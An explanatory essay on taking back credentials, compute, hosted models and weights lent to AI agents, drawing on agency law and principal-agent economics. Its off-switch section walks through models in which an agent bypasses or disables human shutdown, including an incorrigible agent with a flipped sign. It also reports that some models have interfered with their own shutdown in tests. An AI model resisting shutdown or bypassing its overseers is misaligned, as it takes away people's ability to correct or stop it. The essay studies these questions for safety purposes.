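# Taking Back Capabilities Lent to AI Agents

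## What is lent to an AI agent and what it means to take it back

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions. A large language model reads the goal, picks a step (a search, a message, a purchase), carries it out through other software and uses the result to pick the next step. Some agents are consumer products, such as Lola, a Booking.com agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*).

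A language model on its own only produces text. Before it can book a flight, somebody has to supply a login, a means of payment and a computer for it to run on. The people and companies that own these things may later want them back because the job is finished, the agent is misbehaving, or the user has changed their mind.

### Principal, agent, delegation and recall

Much of the vocabulary comes from law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. One of them, the principal, agrees that the other, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Writers on AI have borrowed both words and loosened them. In their usage a principal is the person or organisation that lends a power to act and on whose behalf the agent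 uses it, and an agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts for that principal. Nobody asks whether the software consents. (Computer-security papers stretch the first word further: Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, count agents and online services as principals too.)

In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from an industry group that works on digital identity, Bucci and Lu define delegation as the process by which a principal permits another party to act on its behalf. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. An agent can in turn delegate part of its job to a second agent, and the resulting series of grants is called a delegation chain.

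Bucci and Lu also separate what a system is able to do from what it has the right to do. An employee who is told to stop may still have the office key, but professional norms keep the employee from using it. Software has no such norms, so a program can keep doing anything it is able to do unless some control blocks it. A principal who withdraws permission therefore also needs to remove the program's means of acting.

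Recall covers any way of taking back something lent, including cancelling a password, switching off a server, ending a contract or getting a file deleted. Revocation is narrower and means cancelling a credential or permission so that systems no longer accept it. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines recall differently, as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, once the provider has made it available to the organisations that deploy it. Because this definition depends on the measure's aim, a measure that fails to disable anything can still legally count as a recall, although the result matters more to a principal who wants an agent to stop.

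The usual term for what is lent, "capability", is awkward because AI researchers mostly use it to mean a skill, such as writing code. A lent capability is a power to act that a principal gives to an agent or another organisation, and taking it away doesn't make the model less skilled.

In computer security, "capability" has a still older and narrower meaning. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University traces the term to Dennis and Van Horn, who introduced it in 1966. *Capability-Based Computer Systems*, a survey of machines built on the idea, describes a capability as a kind of ticket that contains an identifier for one object, such as a file or a printer, and the holder's rights over it. The conventional alternative is to attach a list of permitted users to each resource. When Fred asks to open a file, the operating system looks for him on that file's list. The difference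 matters to anyone who wants to take access back, because a name on a list stays in one place, while a capability may have been passed from program to program.

### The four things lent

Of the things lent to an agent, credentials are the closest to that security sense. A credential shows a service that a request is authorized. For agents it is often a token, a piece of data that gives whoever presents it defined access, usually for a limited time. A credential lets the agent use a tool, which is software it can operate, such as a calendar, mailbox or payment system. In an everyday example from Google's help pages, a fitness app asks for access to a user's calendar so that it can display the classes the user has signed up for. The app does not receive the user's Google password, and the user can remove the access at any time from a settings page.

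The second thing lent to an agent is computing power. A small firm might rent a cloud server by the hour so that an agent can work through the firm's invoices overnight. The cloud company lends the server's time to the firm, which lends it to the agent. The machine stays in the cloud company's building.

A hosted model runs on machines its developer controls or rents. Customers send requests and receive answers over a network, while the model stays on those machines. The travel platform Agoda is a typical customer. According to The Tribune's *Agodas AI Assistant Brings Travel Planning and Booking into One Conversation*, Agoda's booking assistant uses OpenAI models for conversation and Google's Gemini for information about restaurants and sights. Agoda can offer the assistant in 21 markets without possessing either model.

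The last thing lent is the model itself, in the form of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. Some developers publish their weights, and a student who downloads them to a laptop can keep using the model offline for years. This is only loosely a loan, since nobody expects the file back, but developers also give weights to selected partners under contracts that end.

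Several parties can lend capabilities to the same agent. A person who books through an assistant like Agoda's may lend it payment details, while Agoda lends it access to live prices and OpenAI lends Agoda the model. Each lender can take back only what it lent. Withdrawing a card affects only the traveller who lent it, but if OpenAI stopped serving Agoda, the assistant couldn't converse with any customer until Agoda found another model.

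Physical possession goes a long way towards deciding how hard a recall will be:

| What is lent | Who physically holds it afterwards | Whose cooperation a recall needs | Can copies exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and tool access | The agent, or software that keeps the credential for it; the account stays with the service | The service that accepts the credential | Yes, of the token and of any data the agent has read; a copied token is useless once the service refuses it |
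| Computing power | The owner of the machines, usually a cloud company | The owner of the machines | Not of the machines, but the programs and data on them can be copied elsewhere |
| A hosted model | The developer, or the cloud company whose machines run the model | The company that answers the requests | Not of the weights, as long as they stay on those machines; customers keep the answers they received |
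| Model weights | Everyone who has received or downloaded them | Every holder of a copy | Yes, without limit, because the weights are an ordinary computer file |

Credentials, computing power and hosted models can be taken back from an AI agent because someone still operates a machine that can refuse the next request. No one has that control over model weights stored on other people's hardware.

The parties in the cooperation column can also act against the principal. A service that can block an agent at the principal's request can also block it without being asked. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, November 2026) reported that United Airlines had banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, whatever the customers might have wanted. Control can also be unclear inside companies. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the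 vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to use the switch when the vendor has built the AI into the customer's software.

### Three results that "taking back" can mean

Someone who says that an agent's access is gone may mean that no new action can start, or, more strongly, that the actions already under way have ended, or that the agent's earlier effects have been undone. People easily confuse these meanings because they are nearly the same for a borrowed lawnmower, but with an agent one can be true without the others.

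Suppose a traveller in Chicago asks an agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon, three weeks away. The traveller connects a calendar and an airline account and approves the payments. By 8 p.m. the agent has bought the flight, sent a booking request to a hotel whose computer processes requests overnight, and emailed the travel dates to a colleague. At 8:05 the meeting in Lisbon falls through, and the traveller removes all of the agent's access.

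Suppose the revocation works perfectly, so the agent can't start any new action. If it tries to reserve a taxi from the airport, the taxi service refuses.

The hotel booking goes ahead anyway. The agent submitted it before five past eight, and the hotel's queue doesn't check the agent's login again, so the hotel confirms the room at midnight. Zhou and Zhang explain that once an agent has submitted a request, only the service executing it can prevent the effect, and that cancelling the agent's credential does not cancel the request. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, start from the same problem, that work already queued elsewhere can outlive both the token and the program that created it. Some of this is unavoidable because, as Bucci and Lu point out, a principal may revoke a delegation while an action is running under it, and someone has to decide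 in advance whether such actions may finish.

After revocation, the airline ticket still exists and the colleague has still read the email. The traveller may well get the fare back another way. The eCFR's *Customer Service Plan* section, part of the US aviation rules, requires airlines to let customers either hold a reservation without paying or cancel it without penalty for at least 24 hours, provided they book a week or more before departure. If the airline offers cancellation, the traveller can undo the purchase within that period, but will have to do it by hand because the agent can no longer get into the booking.

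Tomašev and colleagues class sending an external email as irreversible, along with executing a financial trade and deleting a database, but they class drafting an email as reversible. Reading data is also irreversible, at least in practice. An app that loses access to a Google account may keep data the user has already shared with it, which is why Notebookcheck describes removal as taking effect only from that point on.

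Proposals for handling revocation tend to reflect the same separation, though they rarely state it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for multi-agent systems, describes how the software should respond when a principal withdraws a delegation. It stops new work, then cancels or contains actions in flight, depending on their side effects, and records which actions had already finished. No step reverses a finished action. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on software proxies that act inside a user's accounts, goes slightly further. It proposes that revocation should invalidate credentials, stop pending execution and, where the rules require it, trigger the deletion of data. Deletion undoes the copying of the data, but it cannot undo anything the agent did with the data in the meantime.

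The Lisbon story was also generous in assuming that revocation works perfectly. An agent often reads an approval, prepares its request and commits the change some time later. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that if the principal withdraws the approval in between, the service may still apply the change and report success. The paper collects seventeen security advisories from three agent products in real use, and the flaws they describe have all since been fixed. In twelve cases the approval had never covered what the agent did, and in the other five it remained in effect after the facts it depended on had changed. Products on the market have therefore failed even to block new actions, which is the easiest of the three results to achieve.

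A principal who lends an agent less access in the first place has less to revoke when the job is done. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a real purchase in which an agent from the company Booked AI found, paid for and ticketed a flight without seeing the customer's card number. The agent used a token in place of the card, and the customer's approval covered only one booking at one price. That left very little access to revoke afterwards, though revoking it would not have undone the purchase.

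The other loans can also be only partly taken back. When a cloud company switches off a server, the programs running on it stop, but any requests they have already sent to another company's machine continue. The developer of a hosted model can refuse the next question but cannot control the answers the model has already given. Removing published weights from a developer's website stops new downloads from that site, but existing copies still work.

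A principal may revoke a loan too late, or may not know whether it acted in time. The Chicago traveller had about four hours in which a call to the hotel might have stopped the booking, but a faster hotel system would have left no time at all. If the agent's connection had dropped just after it sent the request, Zhou and Zhang's analysis implies that revocation would have blocked a second attempt without showing whether the first had gone through. Only the hotel's records could show that. Anyone who lends something to an agent therefore has to ask which loans they can take back, how quickly and with what certainty.

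## How control passes to the agent

A lender can lose control of a capability while still holding the password, the contract and the legal right to take it back. Keeping control also requires someone to notice that the agent is doing something wrong, find everything it has passed on, step in before the harm happens, and manage without the agent afterwards. Economists have studied the difficulty of noticing an agent's wrongdoing since the 1970s, under the name principal-agent theory. Their work explains much about AI agents, but not everything, because they had human agents in mind.

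### What the principal cannot see

Economists use "agency" more loosely than lawyers do. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define it as a contract under which one person engages another to perform a service and hands over some of the decisions. Their main example is the manager who runs a company that shareholders own. If both sides look after their own interests, the manager will sometimes make self-serving choices, such as a grander office than the business needs.

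The shareholders can limit this, but doing so costs money. Jensen and Meckling count what the principal spends on monitoring, which for them includes budget limits and operating rules as well as inspections, and what the agent spends on "bonding", meaning guarantees of good behaviour or promises of compensation. They call the loss that still remains the residual loss. It rarely disappears, because past some point another hour of checking costs more than the mistakes it would catch.

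The same calculation applies to a firm whose AI agent pays its invoices. The firm can have a bookkeeper check one payment in twenty and can cap the agent's daily spending. Some wrong payments will still get through, and a firm that has struck a sensible balance will accept them. Bonding works less well here because the agent has no money of its own to pledge, so any guarantee has to come from the company that sold the agent.

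*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) uses a model of what economists now call hidden action to show how much a principal loses by being unable to watch the agent. The agent chooses how hard to work, and effort and luck together produce a result. The principal sees only the result, so pay can depend only on that.

Holmstrom's example is a repairman who looks after a machine that earns money while it runs. If the owner could observe the repairman's effort, the best contract would pay him a fixed wage provided he worked properly, and the machine would run for one unit of time on average before it broke down. An owner who can't observe the effort has to make the wage rise with running time to give the repairman a reason to try. But a careful repairman can be unlucky, and people dislike uncertain wages, so the owner can't tie the wage too closely to running time. Under the best contract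 available, the repairman makes half the effort and the machine runs half as long on average. The model's measure of the two parties' combined welfare falls by a quarter, from 3/4 to 9/16.

Holmstrom also proved that any extra information about the agent's effort, however imperfect, allows a contract that leaves both sides better off. This helps explain why employers use supervision they know is patchy.

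Examples of hidden action by AI agents are easy to find. The firm sees that the agent paid the invoices, but not whether it also copied the list of suppliers. The firm may also have lacked information when it decided to lend the capability. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which draws on agency law and economics, Kolt points out that a buyer can rarely tell in advance whether a general-purpose assistant is up to a specialised job, and may find it hard to tell afterwards whether the assistant did the job well. The law requires human agents to volunteer facts that matter to the principal. This duty is hard to apply to AI agents because scientists have not yet settled how to establish what an AI agent "knows".

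Developers can make software record its own actions automatically, which Kolt also notes is an advantage over employees. A full record partly solves the problem of hidden action, provided somebody reads it, but helps less with hidden information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) adds that even a principal who could inspect a model's internal states might be unable to infer from them what the agent intends.

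### Pay, reputation and dismissal

An AI agent can go wrong without the self-interest that causes the problem in Jensen and Meckling's account. Kolt gives the example of a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell or which selling methods to avoid. Nobody could list every such limit in advance, so the user gives the agent discretion along with the money. The agent may then reach the target in a way the user would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

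Employers deal with this partly through pay, but that part of the theory applies poorly to AI agents. Holmstrom's owner got some effort out of the repairman by tying the wage to the machine's performance, which worked because the repairman wanted the wage. AI agents don't value money by default. A developer could perhaps train one to care about its own funds, but Kolt, following the philosopher Matthew Oliver, observes that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Pay also wouldn't fix the many failures that come from a lack of competence rather than motive, such as a customer-service agent misstating the refund policy in an unusual case.

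Reputation works little better with agents. A builder who cheats a customer risks losing the next one, and cares about that. The agent has no such stake, but its developer may have a large one, so some of the incentive moves to the developer. That helps with faults that affect many customers, but probably much less with a single odd payment at one firm, which the developer may never hear about.

Dismissal removes a human worker, and the threat of it keeps workers in line. Most employers get far more use from the threat than from dismissal itself. The threat has no effect on an AI agent unless the agent has been built to value its own continued operation, which would give it a reason to resist being stopped. The lender therefore has to rely on actually stopping the agent. A right of recall that would be adequate for an employee, because it would seldom be used, may be inadequate for software.

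Not everyone shares Kolt's pessimism about incentives. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* holds that principals still have two workable tools: narrowing the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and designing incentive schemes for it. A lender can clearly use the first, for example by setting a daily spending cap. The second seems more doubtful. Developers shape what a model does through the reward signals they use in training, but a small firm that rents an agent can't retrain it and has to accept the incentives the developer built in.

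### Subagents and speed

Agents also lend capabilities to other agents. Kolt describes AutoGPT, an early and rudimentary AI agent that could create other agents to help with its tasks. If an agent starts three helpers and each of those starts three more, thirteen programs hold some part of what the principal lent, but the principal set up only one of them.

Under common law, a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. In both cases, someone makes a decision that the principal can ask about later. An AI agent may start a helper as a routine step, without making a deliberate decision of this kind.

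The information problem grows with each agent added to the chain. A subagent receives only the inputs for its own task and reports to the agent that created it. The principal learns only what the first agent reports, which may be a one-line summary. Suppose the traveller's agent from the Lisbon trip had given a subagent the login to a hotel account. A traveller who later removed "the agent's access" would be thinking of the calendar and the airline, and might not know that a subagent had the hotel login. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who compares agents that nobody knows how to identify or turn off to satellites that became space junk after their owners launched and forgot them.

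Speed makes these problems worse. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. He wrote that we had better be quite sure the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really want. If an agent takes one action a second and its supervisor checks the log every 15 minutes, the agent can take 900 actions between checks, and more during any delay in stopping it.

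The obvious remedy is to make the agent ask for the user's consent before it acts. AutoGPT did this, but its documentation described a future in which the agent would have more autonomy and need consent only for selected actions. That is understandable, because a user who has approved two hundred harmless requests will approve the next one without reading it, or will turn the requests off. Each of these steps is reasonable given the evidence at the time, and the user never decides to give up control.

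Kolt doubts that human oversight is enough on its own, because people buy agents to avoid doing the work themselves. A second AI system could monitor the agent as fast as it acts, and researchers are developing such monitors. But a monitor may share the agent's faults. It also only detects problems, so a person or another program still has to withdraw the access.

### Whether an agent would let itself be switched off

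None of the ways of losing control described so far require the agent to resist. AI safety researchers have long worried that a capable agent might resist. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An agent pursuing almost any goal is more likely to reach it if it stays on.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built a small mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* to find out when this reasoning holds. A robot is considering an action worth some amount U, possibly negative, to a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it has only a probability distribution over U. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human, who knows U, to allow it or press the off switch.

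A human who always chooses correctly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's probabilities. If the robot doesn't wait, it must choose between acting and switching off without knowing U, and the better option is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

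Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to U = +10 and 0.3 to U = −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the action if U is positive and blocks it if U is negative, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is worth 6 more because the human prevents the bad outcome, so an agent that reasons this way has an incentive to keep its off switch working.

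People make mistakes, though. If the human chooses wrongly one time in five, they allow the good action only 80% of the time, which contributes 5.6, and the bad one 20% of the time, which subtracts 1.2. Waiting is then worth 4.4, which is still more than acting is worth. But if the robot is certain that U = +10 and the human has the same error rate, acting is worth 10 and waiting only 8, so the robot acts without asking.

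| What the agent believes | How often the human errs | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −20 | Never | 1 | 7 | Wait |
| 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −20 | One time in five | 1 | 4.4 | Wait |
| 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −20 | One time in two | 1 | 0.5 | Act |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | One time in five | 7 | 6.8 | Act |
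| Certain of +10 | One time in five | 10 | 8 | Act |

With these payoffs and a human who errs one time in five, the robot stops deferring once it is more than about 89% confident that the action is good, even if it isn't malicious. In the third row the human is in effect tossing a coin, so the decision gives the robot no information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch that goes off at random to a lightning strike, which a sensible machine would guard against. Their example of justified disobedience is a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool, because it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

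The paper treats human error a little more realistically than the table does, by making mistakes rarer when more is at stake. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it derives the incentive to wait, Δ, as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more readily the human allows the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Δ rises with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgment, and falls as the robot's opinion for or against the action gets stronger. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later dropped the bell-curve assumption and showed that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

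Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants defers more and achieves less, and that the loss grows as the number of options rises. A developer who sells agents on their performance therefore has a reason to give them much less doubt than would be safest.

The result also depends on conditions that a real lender may not meet. One is that asking the human causes no loss. In the example with a fallible human, waiting beats acting by 3.4, so an agent would do better not to ask if each question lost more than that through delay or missed business. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name another condition, that the human's decision must be the robot's only source of information about U. If there are other sources, the robot may do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related finding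 by Milli and colleagues that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys every order. A single design may therefore not provide both obedience and the best results.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises what seems to be the most serious objection for a lender. The robot's uncertainty about what the human wants in the off-switch game has to be of the right kind, and Carey asks what happens if a programmer has made a mistake. In one example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the human values. In one agent out of ten, a programming mistake has flipped a sign, so the agent calculates +54 where the true figure is −50. This faulty agent expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever the human values, and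 nothing the human tells it can change its choice. It causes the loss of 50 in one case out of twenty, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than all the other cases can add to it. An off switch that the agent may choose to obey doesn't help, because the agent expects no benefit from obeying it.

Carey then makes the agent shut down on command regardless of its calculations. The human can now order the safe action and stop any agent that disobeys, which earns 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. This fails again if the agent can find a way to reach its goal that bypasses the switch. The usual fixes don't help much either. If the designer rewards the agent generously for shutting down, it shuts down all the time and does no work. If the reward exactly matches what the agent gives up, a slight net gain or loss from bypassing the switch decides whether the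 agent bypasses it.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small piece of code that someone has checked, and should not require all of the agent's beliefs and values to be right. People use an off switch when their other assurances have failed, which is when the agent's judgment is least trustworthy. The most useful controls for a lender therefore work without the agent's agreement, such as a bank's ability to refuse a payment.

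*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) relaxes a different assumption, that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its example, an assistant helps a user delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two systems its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

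| Operating system | Value of running old-system code | Value of running new-system code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it would run. A user with the old system would get −1 on average by agreeing, so they refuse. A user with the new system would get +2 on average, so they agree. The policy's overall average is 1. The assistant and user do better if the assistant runs the old-system code without asking, since at worst that code fails harmlessly, and asks only about the new-system code. The user then knows which code they are being asked about, and the average rises to 7/4. So even an assistant that wants exactly what the user wants, working for a perfectly rational user, does best by bypassing the user half the time.

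If the user knows everything the agent knows, or the agent can tell the user everything it has observed, always waiting for the user's decision is an optimal policy. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the user only some of the missing information can reduce their control. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a user who sees only the first digit of the version number gets asked every time. Once the user can see the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the user has less say. A lender who invests in better dashboards may therefore get better results from an agent without getting more opportunities to stop it.

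Other researchers have tried to prevent the problem by design. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, with the off-switch game as a special case, and has the agent learn when to act alone and when to ask. The agent's incentive to ask now comes from rewards the designers set, rather than from doubt about human wishes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of goals which, in an adapted one-step version of Garber and colleagues' game, guarantee that the agent is "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. Carey's question of what happens when the installed goals differ from the intended ones still applies to both approaches.

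In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts this evidence but considers it far too limited to show that future agents would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. Thorstad also argues on theoretical grounds that an agent may prefer to carry on and still stop when asked. A dog that has picked up something foul would rather eat it but drops it on command. A human's request to stop is a sign that carrying on may do harm, and an agent with any concern for human wishes will take that into account.

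Thorstad also describes a drawback of removing the preference for staying on. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs of a coin-collecting game. When pressing a button would prolong the game and bring more coins within reach, an ordinary agent presses it, while theirs choose at random between the short and long games and so give up coins.

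Carey and Thorstad disagree mainly about how badly the agent's values have gone wrong by the time someone wants to stop it. A clear request with a reason should usually work if the values are roughly right, but no request will work if they contain something like a flipped sign. A lender usually can't tell these cases apart from outside, which is an argument for controls that work in both.

### When the lender can't do without the agent

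A lender may decide to leave an agent running even when the agent is perfectly obedient and the switch always works. One obstacle Kolt mentions is that terminating an agent may be too costly when the stakes are high. Suppose that, for the firm with the invoice agent, stopping it without warning would cost $40,000 in late fees and emergency staff. The firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a fault that would cost $200,000. The expected loss from carrying on is $20,000, so the firm carries on. It would stop the agent only if it thought the chance of a fault was above 20%. These figures are invented, but any lender faces the same comparison. The cost of stopping also tends to rise as staff move to other work and other systems come to rely on the agent's output.

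OpenAI had trouble withdrawing GPT-4o even though it hosted the model and had the technical control to remove it. In August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from its ChatGPT app. Many users had built habits around GPT-4o, and some had grown attached to its manner. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after users had six months to get used to its successors.

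The case shows that a lender can depend on a capability because its customers do. OpenAI could manage without GPT-4o, but it couldn't ignore the people who thought they needed it. However, OpenAI was replacing a product, so the case doesn't show that it would have restored a model it believed to be dangerous, and it did eventually withdraw GPT-4o.

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power or any sudden leap in AI capabilities. These institutions have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, customers, soldiers and voters. As AI takes over more of those roles, the institutions need people less and have weaker reasons to heed them. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, and competitors who hold back fall behind. A society might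 eventually have the legal power to take its systems back but be unable to run them, or be unwilling to accept the losses from doing so. Kulveit and colleagues think this could amount to an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it would take international coordination, regulation and new research.

Things may not go that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. The loss of power is the easier assumption to question, because people who notice it can pass laws, go on strike or take their business elsewhere. Anyone who predicts this drift has to explain why none of these responses works.

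Dependence also differs from loss of control. A city depends completely on its water company but can still replace the managers, because other people know how to run a waterworks. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI may remove this safeguard if one day no people know how to do the work. The disagreement is about whether the lenders keep an alternative available, which a single firm can decide for itself.

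The invoice firm could keep a bookkeeper who knows the payment system, or a contract with a second supplier. If this cut the cost of a sudden stop from $40,000 to $5,000, the firm would have reason to stop the agent at a suspicion of 2.5% instead of 20%. A fallback therefore reduces the harm a recall causes and also makes the lender willing to act earlier, on much weaker evidence.

In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology-services company Concentrix gives similar advice on retiring agents in an orderly way. He recommends reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity to check whether it has been doing what everyone assumed. He also recommends mapping who uses the agent, and which systems and other agents interact with it, to see what would break if it were removed. Staff should plan the replacement beforehand, he advises, and deactivate the agent before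 deleting anything, so that they can restore it quickly if the replacement fails. This advice is based on experience and common sense, and the article gives no figures on how often it works.

A fallback that nobody has used may not work, so planning on paper probably isn't enough. The bookkeeper may have forgotten the procedure, or the second supplier may turn out to rent its model from the same developer as the first. A firm can find this out cheaply by switching the agent off for a day of its choosing and having people or the other supplier do the work. The main difficulty is paying for the fallback, which costs money every month but is needed only when something goes wrong. That makes it easy to cut when a competitor without one is charging less.

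## The legal right to take back delegated authority

A firm that has kept a fallback can manage without its agent. Whether it has the legal right to end the agent's authority depends mostly on private law, the rules for dealings between people and companies. Judges developed those rules for human agents such as buyers, brokers and directors, so it helps to see how they work for a person before applying them to software.

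### Ending a human agent's authority

In law, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the action. The principal can therefore end the authority by telling the agent to stop. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, revocation takes effect as soon as the agent has notice of it, despite any earlier agreement between them, even a promise never to revoke.

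Samuel Williston's treatise on contracts also treats revocation as effective even when it violates a contract (*Termination Of Agent's Authority*). The person who revokes the authority may still owe damages for the breach. Suppose a café chain hires Dana as its coffee buyer for a calendar year at $5,000 a month, then withdraws her authority and dismisses her without good reason on 31 March. She can no longer buy coffee in the chain's name, but she can claim the nine months' pay she has lost, $45,000, less what she earns or could reasonably have earned elsewhere. The usual justification is that money can make up for lost pay, while nobody should have to accept contracts made by a representative they no longer want.

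Authority can also end without notice from the principal, once circumstances have changed so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. If a human assistant arranging the Lisbon trip saw that the meeting had disappeared from the calendar, their authority to book the hotel would probably end immediately. An AI agent might see the same calendar and draw no conclusion from it.

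The main exception to the right to revoke is a power given as security. A borrower who pledges shares for a loan may give the bank the power to sell them if the repayments stop. This power would not protect the bank if the borrower could cancel it before the sale, so the borrower cannot revoke it unless the two have agreed otherwise. It ends when the borrower pays off the debt, when the bank gives it up, or when using it becomes illegal or impossible.

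Writing "irrevocable" into an ordinary agency contract doesn't create a power given as security, which has to protect an interest of the holder or a third person. The firm with the invoice agent can withdraw that agent's authority at any time, since the agent pays the firm's own bills. But if the firm borrows money and lets the lender's software collect repayments directly from its sales account, the lender could well hold a power given as security. The firm would then have no right to cut the software off until it had repaid the loan.

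### Suppliers who have not heard

Revocation ends the agent's authority as between principal and agent, but third parties may still be able to rely on apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that someone acts for the principal. Under the Restatement, it can outlast actual authority, ending only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal.

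Suppose Dana has bought beans from the same roaster for two years and the chain has paid every bill. At 10:00 one Monday the chain phones Dana and withdraws her authority to buy. At 10:04 she orders $12,000 of beans anyway, and the roaster confirms the order at once. At 11:00 the chain emails the roaster to say that Dana no longer buys for it.

Dana's actual authority ended at 10:00, but two years of paid bills gave the roaster good reason to think she was still the chain's buyer, so the chain had a contract at 10:04. The 11:00 email prevents the roaster from relying on later orders but doesn't affect this one. The chain must pay for the beans or compensate the roaster for refusing them. If the roaster can resell them for only $9,000, refusing costs the chain $3,000. The chain can try to recover that from Dana, who broke her duty to stay within her authority.

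Small changes to the facts move the loss:

| What happens | Who bears the loss on the 10:04 order |
|---|---|
| Dana hears at 10:00, the roaster at 11:00 | The chain, which can claim against Dana |
| Dana hears at 10:00, the roaster at 10:02 | The roaster, if it fills the order anyway |
| Dana misses the call and hears only at 10:30 | The chain, with no claim against Dana for exceeding her authority |
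| The roaster is new and has only Dana's word that she buys for the chain | The roaster at first, but it can claim against Dana |

In the second row, an email sent an hour earlier would have saved the chain the whole $3,000. In the third, Dana still had actual authority at 10:04 because she had no notice that it had ended. The last row applies the rule that agents can't create apparent authority by vouching for themselves.

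Singapore's law, which draws heavily on English cases, reaches the same result. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* gives nearly the same example, in which a principal ends an agency, the former agent makes a contract with someone who doesn't know the agency has ended, and the principal has to honour it. The reason is commercial. Without this rule, every supplier would have to check with the principal before accepting an order, and principals would have less reason to control their agents.

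Singapore's courts usually base the rule on estoppel, which stops people from going back on an impression they gave once somebody has relied on it. But the Restatement treats estoppel as a separate ground, which can make a principal liable even if it gave no such impression. This ground applies when the principal knows that others wrongly believe someone is its agent, and may act on that belief, but takes no reasonable steps to correct them. If a chain learned that Dana was approaching new roasters in its name, it would be taking a risk by keeping quiet.

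By Tuesday the chain may want the beans after all, perhaps because prices have jumped. Apparent authority protects only the roaster, so the chain would have to adopt the order, which lawyers call ratification. In Singapore it must adopt the whole order, within a reasonable time, and it will generally lose its claim against Dana by doing so.

Real cases are rarely as clear as Dana's. A Delaware company removed its general manager two days before the manager signed a contract with a marketing firm. Morris James' *Superior Court Denies SJ, Leaves For Jury Whether Agent Had Authority* reports that the judge declined to rule for the marketing firm without a trial and left a jury to decide whether the manager had authority. Schlam Stone's *Company Bound by Apparent Authority it Created in Former Officer* describes a 2014 New York case in which a company had to complete a real estate sale because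 its former president had signed for it.

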